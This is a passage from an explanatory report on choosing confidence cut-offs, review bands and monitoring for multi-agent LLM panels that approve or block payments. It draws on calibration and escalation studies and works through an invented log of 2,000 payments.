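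Those review shares are only a rough guide, because many systems state their confidence in round numbers, which leaves few possible cut-offs. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen sent 61.9% of audits for review and MiniMax only 33.9%. Qwen had no cut-off closer to the target, so its reliability was higher than it needed to be. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and met the target only by sending every audit to a clinician.

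Sending too few cases for review can also be a problem. GLM-5.2 escalated 10.9% of audits and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, with a lower bound of 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised that bound to 76%, because they would have seen too few of the model's mistakes.

No clinician reviewed the escalated audits. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. When they lowered this figure to 80% and chose new cut-offs, the average share of audits needing review rose from 53% to 76% across all systems and a range of reliability targets. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, every audit then had to go to a person.

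The assumption also treats every escalated audit as equally easy to review. That is doubtful, because the agent may be unsure about the same audits that people find hard. If reviewers got only 75% of the escalated audits right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify with its original cut-off, which requires reviewer accuracy of at least 67.7%, but GPT-5.4 would not, because its cut-off requires 80.5%. A payments company should measure its reviewers on the invoices that the pipeline escalates, and count the frauds they release separately from the sound payments they block.

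## Setting the threshold from past decisions

Many pipelines ask each agent how confident it is in its verdict. To use these figures, a payments company needs to know how often payments turned out to be harmful when an agent objected with a given level of confidence, and it can learn that only from past decisions. Suppose it instead read an objection made with 70% confidence as a 70% chance of harm, and compared that with the break-even point of 4.8%, which is B/(B + H). An agent that objects will nearly always state a confidence above 50%, so nearly every objection would exceed the break-even point, and one agent's objection would be enough to stop a payment.

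### What 90% confidence is worth

A well-calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Language models are often poorly calibrated, and the size of the error varies by question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

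One set varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. The models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true chance. For the one-year range, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. Reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on this set, compared with 15.0 for ordinary chat models.

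This pattern is a problem for a panel because agents overstate their confidence most on hard cases, where they are also more likely to disagree. The models were also overconfident when they judged ready-made answers, about half of which were false. Panel members do a similar task.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which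 is newer than several models that beat it. Models also get better Brier scores by being right more often, so the score doesn't measure calibration alone.

### Models that decide for themselves when to escalate

A company could set no numeric threshold and let each agent decide when to pass a case to a person. Each agent then applies an implicit threshold that nobody at the company chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this threshold in eight models from four families. Their main tests scored the models' predictions against records of real human decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

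Each model first made a prediction using a hint, such as the share of applicants with a high credit score who got their loans. The hint showed how reliable the prediction was likely to be. The model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. By comparing cases with stronger and weaker hints, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time.

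That escalation point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family. It was 56% for the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 81% for the 397-billion-parameter version. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so according to the fitted line, they would escalate most cases even when the hint was perfectly reliable.

The prompts in these tests didn't mention costs, so no escalation point was wrong in itself. The single figures are also rough, because they come from straight lines fitted to results that sometimes rose and fell. Even so, a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would probably get far fewer escalations with the same instructions.

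Telling the models how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation helped some of them. If a wrong answer is four times as bad, a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Given this ratio, Qwen3.5-9B improved only slightly, making the better choice in 63.9% of cases, up from 62.0%. Extended reasoning alone didn't help it, but combining extended reasoning with the ratio raised the figure to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio alone, and to 87.1% with more reasoning as well.

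DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that a low estimate is the only reason a model escalates. The inferred estimate was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. For GPT-5-mini, it averaged 80%, close to the actual accuracy of 78%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

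Even a small bias does damage when the threshold is close to 100%. A payments agent should pay only if it is at least 95.2% sure that the invoice is sound. If it overestimates that probability by 4 points, it will pay invoices that are only 91.2% likely to be sound. Paying such an invoice has an expected cost of 8.8, compared with 4.6 for holding it.

The researchers corrected the arithmetic by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model then chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training. Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation. The model still did the sums correctly, but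 it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. A payments company that trained its agents this way would still have to get that figure from past decisions and give it to them.

### Confidence stated during a debate

Wang and colleagues' debating agents became more confident even when they were wrong, and other studies found a similar rise. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), opposing debaters put their chance of winning at 72.9% on average at the start and 83.3% by the end, although two opponents' chances can't add up to more than 100%. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect, and neither ever stated less than 60% confidence. A model that gave in to its opponent usually became more confident. The debates also corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had been wrong with more than 90% confidence.

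A bigger problem for an override threshold is that agents' confidence may rise more during debate when they are wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that average confidence rose by 5.5 points, to 93.1%, in debates that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points, to 89.3%, in debates that ended with a wrong one. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from almost nine points to less than four. On this evidence, a company should set its cut-off on the confidence that agents state before the debate.

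By contrast, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) found that confidence predicted correctness slightly better after discussion than before. Three GPT-5.5 agents judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 53.5% of the time before discussion and 60.6% after it. Confidence was a poor guide in both rounds, though. Verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. A company should therefore record confidence both before and after discussion and check which better predicted harm in its own cases.

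A threshold on confidence scores may not work with small models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, running debates among ten copies of each. Before the debates, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidence scores were exactly 100. Right answers had slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, but in all six comparisons the gap was smaller after a debate than after the agents had revised their answers alone.

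The company could also try other signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the spread of a model's token probabilities (how evenly it distributes probability over possible next words) separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does, though those probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains agents to state better-calibrated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Either signal might rank objections better, but the company would still need past outcomes to learn what a given score means.

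### An invented log of 2,000 payments

Suppose the payments company has a log of 2,000 invoices that it paid, and it later found out which payments were harmful. The figures are invented. The log leaves out invoices with two or more objections because the company already blocks those payments.

The three agents unanimously approved 1,800 of the payments, and 9 of those (0.5%) were harmful. The other 200 drew one objection each, and 19 of them were harmful. The table sorts these 200 by the objecting agent's confidence before discussion. As before, a missed harm costs 100 and a false block costs 5.

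| Stated confidence | Objections | Harmful | Share harmful | Saving from blocking this band | Saving from blocking this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | −190 | 995 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 2 | 4% | −40 | 1,185 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 220 | 1,225 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 425 | 1,005 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 580 | 580 |

For example, blocking the 40 payments in the 0.7–0.8 band prevents 4 harms, which saves 400, but also stops 36 sound payments, which costs 180, for a net saving of 220. Blocking every payment that drew an objection saves 995 compared with paying them all, and the saving peaks at 1,225 with a cut-off of 0.7. The cost rule gives the same cut-off, because 0.7 is where the share of harmful payments in a band first exceeds 4.8%. A conformal cut-off would not depend on what each kind of error costs.

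The agents in this example are badly overconfident. When they object, they state an average confidence of about 66%, but only 9.5% of the payments are harmful. The cut-off still works because payments with more confident objections are more often harmful. If more confident objections were not right more often, as in Ji's panel, no cut-off would do much better than blocking every payment that draws an objection or blocking none.

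The log can also help a company that is unsure of its costs. In the 0.7–0.8 band, the rule blocks nine sound payments for each harmful one, so blocking is worthwhile if a missed harm costs more than nine times as much as a false block. In the next band down, the ratio is 24 to 1. A cut-off of 0.7 is therefore the best of the five for any cost ratio between 9 and 24, so the finance team doesn't have to agree on exactly 20.

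But no cut-off in the table would catch the 9 harmful payments that all three agents approved, almost a third of the 28 harmful payments in the log. Only 0.5% of unanimously approved payments were harmful, which is far below the break-even point, so the company is right to make these payments unless it finds another way to identify the harmful ones.

### What fifty payments can't settle

The choice between a cut-off of 0.6 and one of 0.7 depends on only 50 of the 2,000 payments in the log, and two of those 50 were harmful. The exact binomial method that Badshah and colleagues use for their error limits gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 13.7% for the true rate of harmful payments in that band. The break-even point of 4.8% is well inside this interval, so we can't tell from the log which cut-off is better. If one more of the 50 payments had been harmful, the cut-off of 0.6 would have saved 1,290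 and beaten the cut-off of 0.7.

The bands on either side are uncertain too. The intervals are 0.3% to 8.7% for the lowest band and 2.8% to 23.7% for the 0.7–0.8 band, and both include 4.8%. The log clearly supports blocking only above 0.8. To show that a band with a true rate of 4% is below 4.8%, the company would need about 2,500 objections in that band, which would take about 100,000 payments at the rate in this log.

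A statistical model can use data from the other bands to estimate the rate of harm in the 0.6–0.7 band. If we assume that the log-odds of harm rise linearly with stated confidence, the estimate is about 4.5%, which is so close to break-even that the choice between cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 hardly matters on average. We would choose based on something else, such as how many held payments the staff can handle. A cut-off of 0.6 holds 120 payments in the log, while 0.7 holds 70.

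The table also treats the three agents as interchangeable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results suggest that this is risky when the agents run on different models, because a confidence of 0.8 from one may mean the same as 0.6 from another. But dividing 19 harms among three agents leaves about six for each, too few to set separate cut-offs reliably. A reasonable compromise is to start with a single cut-off and give an agent its own once it has made enough objections to show that its confidence means something different.

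### A reviewer who makes mistakes

So far the company can only pay or block. Suppose it can also send a disputed payment to a reviewer. The calculation has to include the reviewer's mistakes. Let R be the cost of a review, m the share of harmful payments that the reviewer wrongly releases (the miss rate), and f the share of sound payments that the reviewer wrongly blocks. If p is the probability that the payment is harmful, the expected costs are:

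- paying: pH
- blocking: (1 − p)B
- reviewing: R + pmH + (1 − p)fB

Reviewing is cheaper than paying when R + pmH + (1 − p)fB < pH. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (R + fB) / ((1 − m)H + fB).

Reviewing is cheaper than blocking when R + pmH + (1 − p)fB < (1 − p)B, which gives

p < ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − f)B + mH).

The review band is the range between these two limits. Below it the company should pay, and above it the company should block.

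Suppose a review costs 1 and the reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of sound payments. The next table shows the review band for different miss rates and the results of applying each band to the invented log. The last two columns include the cost of the reviews.

| Reviewer's miss rate | Review band | Objections to review | Saving with the review band | Saving if the reviewer sees every objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
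| 20% | 1.9% to 14.3% | 170 | 1,394 | 1,230 |
| 50% | 3.0% to 6.4% | 50 | 1,251 | 660 |
| 80% | none | 0 | 1,225 | 90 |

With a miss rate of 20%, the reviewer should see every objection with a stated confidence below 0.8, and the company should block the decision without review when confidence is 0.8 or higher. This saves 169 more than the best rule without a reviewer. With a miss rate of 50%, only objections in the 0.6–0.7 band are worth reviewing, and the gain shrinks to 26. With a miss rate of 80%, the lower limit (7.3%) is above the upper one (4.1%), so review is never the cheapest choice, whatever the probability of harm.

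The last column shows why a company shouldn't send every disagreement to a person. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful payments adds almost nothing that way, because the company was already right to block the payments that drew the 30 most confident objections, and the reviewer releases about two of the 11 harmful payments among them. If the reviewer misses half of the harmful payments, reviewing every objection is much worse than having no reviewer.

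DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume the human is always right. With a perfect reviewer at the same price, the review band would run from 1% to 80%, and every objection in the log would fall inside it. A company that designed its pipeline on that assumption and then hired a reviewer with a 50% miss rate would save 660 (second row, last column), instead of the 1,225 it could have saved without any reviews.

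The two limits of the band meet at the ordinary break-even point, B/(B + H). From this we can work out the most that a review can be worth:

R < (1 − m − f) × BH / (B + H).

In the payments example, BH/(B + H) is 4.76, so the company should never pay more than 3.3 for a review by someone who misses 20% of harmful payments, or more than 1.9 if the reviewer misses 50%. If a review costs 1, the band disappears once the miss rate reaches 69%.

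A miss rate that high is possible on subtle cases. The London arbiters dismissed about three-quarters of the AI's flags on cancers found later, though some of those cancers may not have been detectable yet. They dismissed very few of its flags on more visible cancers. Obvious and subtle cases may therefore need separate review bands.

The company also has to estimate the miss rate from data. Suppose it adds 20 known frauds to a reviewer's queue, and the reviewer releases four. The estimated miss rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If the true rate were 44%, the review band would end at 7.3%, and the company should block the 0.7–0.8 band instead of reviewing it.

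### Blocked payments leave no outcome

The invented log is complete because the company paid every invoice in it. Once the rule takes effect with a cut-off of 0.7, the company will stop paying invoices like the 70 in the top three bands, and it may never learn how many of the unpaid invoices were harmful. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, which has to grant a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it.

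Suppose the company updates its figures after another 2,000 payments just like the first, using only the invoices it paid. Of these, 130 had drawn objections, and 4 of the 130 (3.1%) turned out to be harmful. Because that rate is below the break-even point, an analyst might wrongly conclude that objections aren't worth acting on and switch the rule off. Counting every blocked payment as a harm prevented would be just as misleading, because 55 of the 70 blocked payments were sound.

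*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the error rate on cases with known outcomes can differ from the true error rate no matter how many such cases are collected. Statisticians could adjust for this if past decisions depended only on recorded facts, but a clerk may have blocked an invoice because of something unrecorded, such as the supplier's tone of voice. In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how a test's measured accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they have selected for a definitive test.

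The simplest remedy is to run the new rule silently first. The agents assess each payment and the pipeline records what the new rule would have done, but the company's existing rule still decides. In the example, a silent run over 2,000 payments would give the company a complete log but cost it the 1,225 that the best cut-off could have saved. The company can avoid some of that cost by running the agents on old payments whose outcomes it already knows, as long as they see only the information available at the time.

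A silent run also shows how often a rule fires. In Ji's panel, one agent plays a skeptic with a veto, but the code checks for a two-agent majority first. The veto matters only when no two agents agree, so the skeptic can never stop a claim that the other two accept. A designer might miss this when reading the prompts, but would notice it after a month of logs with hardly any vetoes.

After launch, the company can keep learning by releasing a random sample of blocked payments. It should do this only where it can undo the harm, such as when the bank can still recall the payment. The sample must be random because staff who pick the payments themselves will choose the ones that look safest. If the company releases one blocked payment in ten, it should count each result ten times when it updates the table.

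The company loses least and learns most by releasing payments near the cut-off. Releasing a payment from the 0.7–0.8 band costs 5.5 more on average than blocking it. Releasing one from the top band costs 58 more, and the company already has little doubt about payments in that band.

A pipeline that orders medicines can't release harmful decisions to see what happens, so expert opinion may have to stand in for the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach to predict recovery after cardiac arrest, where the outcome of interest is never observed for some patients. It tests the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' judgements of what would have happened for the rest. Those judgements are imperfect, so a company that uses this method should report results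 for the two groups separately.

Records of paid invoices can also be misleading, because some harms take months to surface and others never do. The 9 harmful payments among the unanimous approvals are only the ones somebody found. The company should wait until most frauds would have surfaced before it counts a payment as sound, even though this means working with older data.

### Choose the cut-off on one set of payments and test it on another

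The cut-off that performed best of the five on one log probably did so partly by luck, and the same may be true of Minority Sentinel's thresholds. The company should therefore estimate the saving on a separate set of payments. The objections include only 19 harms, so splitting the log in half would leave about ten in each part. The company would do better to choose the cut-off on old payments and test it in the silent run. That would also show whether a cut-off chosen on last year's payments still works on this year's, which a random split can't show.

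Another approach is to fix a short list of candidates in advance and require stronger evidence for each. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, do this for a small model that passes uncertain steps to a larger one. In their programming test, they tried 45 combinations of settings on a calibration set and kept those that met their targets for success rate and use of the larger model. The statistical test for each combination gets stricter as they try more of them. For example, confirming a 5% error limit takes 59 error-free cases with one candidate and 90 with five.

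If no combination passes, Farzaneh and Simeone's system uses the small model alone. That keeps the cost of the larger model within budget, but it would be dangerous where mistakes are hard to undo. In those settings, a pipeline should hold or escalate disputed cases until a cut-off passes the same test.

A band with no recorded harms may still have a harm rate above the break-even point. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing n harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean record of n cases is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. For thirty harmless payments, that is 10%, twice the break-even point. The number of cases needed grows quickly with the cost of a missed harm. If that cost were 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even point would be 0.05%, and the company would need about 6,000 harmless cases, instead of 62, to be confident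 that paying was right.

### When to start again

A cut-off is specific to the agents, prompts and payments that produced the log. Suppose a new version of the model ranks payments just as well, but its confidence scores are all 0.1 lower. A cut-off of 0.7 will then have the same effect as 0.8 did before, and the saving will fall from 1,225 to 1,005. If the scores are 0.1 higher instead, the saving will fall only to 1,185. ConfidenceBench gives no reason to expect newer models to be better calibrated, and the differences within model families in *Act or Escalate?* are larger than 0.1.

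After changing a model or prompt, the company can run the new agents on the old payments, whose outcomes it already knows, and fill in the table again. This way it doesn't have to wait for new frauds. Even a small prompt change is a reason to do this. The company should also ask its supplier for a fixed model version, since otherwise the model could change without anyone noticing.

Past payments are a less useful guide when the mix of cases has changed. If the odds of harm double and the agents behave as before, the share of harmful payments rises from 2.5% to 4.9% in the lowest band and from 4% to 7.7% in the next. Both shares would then be above the break-even point, so every objection should block a payment. If the odds halve, 0.7 is still the best of the five cut-offs. A company that expects more fraud, such as after taking on many new suppliers, should lower its cut-off before the new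 figures come in.

Badshah and colleagues' thresholds still held when the web searches returned different pages. But the judge and the questions stayed the same, so we can't tell from this result whether the thresholds would hold if either of those changed.

Outcomes arrive slowly, so the company should also monitor the number of objections and their stated confidence, which are available at once. A sudden shift in either suggests that something has changed. In the invented log, one payment in ten draws an objection, so a week with 500 payments should produce roughly 50 objections, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 65. This check can't detect new frauds that all the agents miss, so the company should also investigate a random sample of the payments they approve unanimously.
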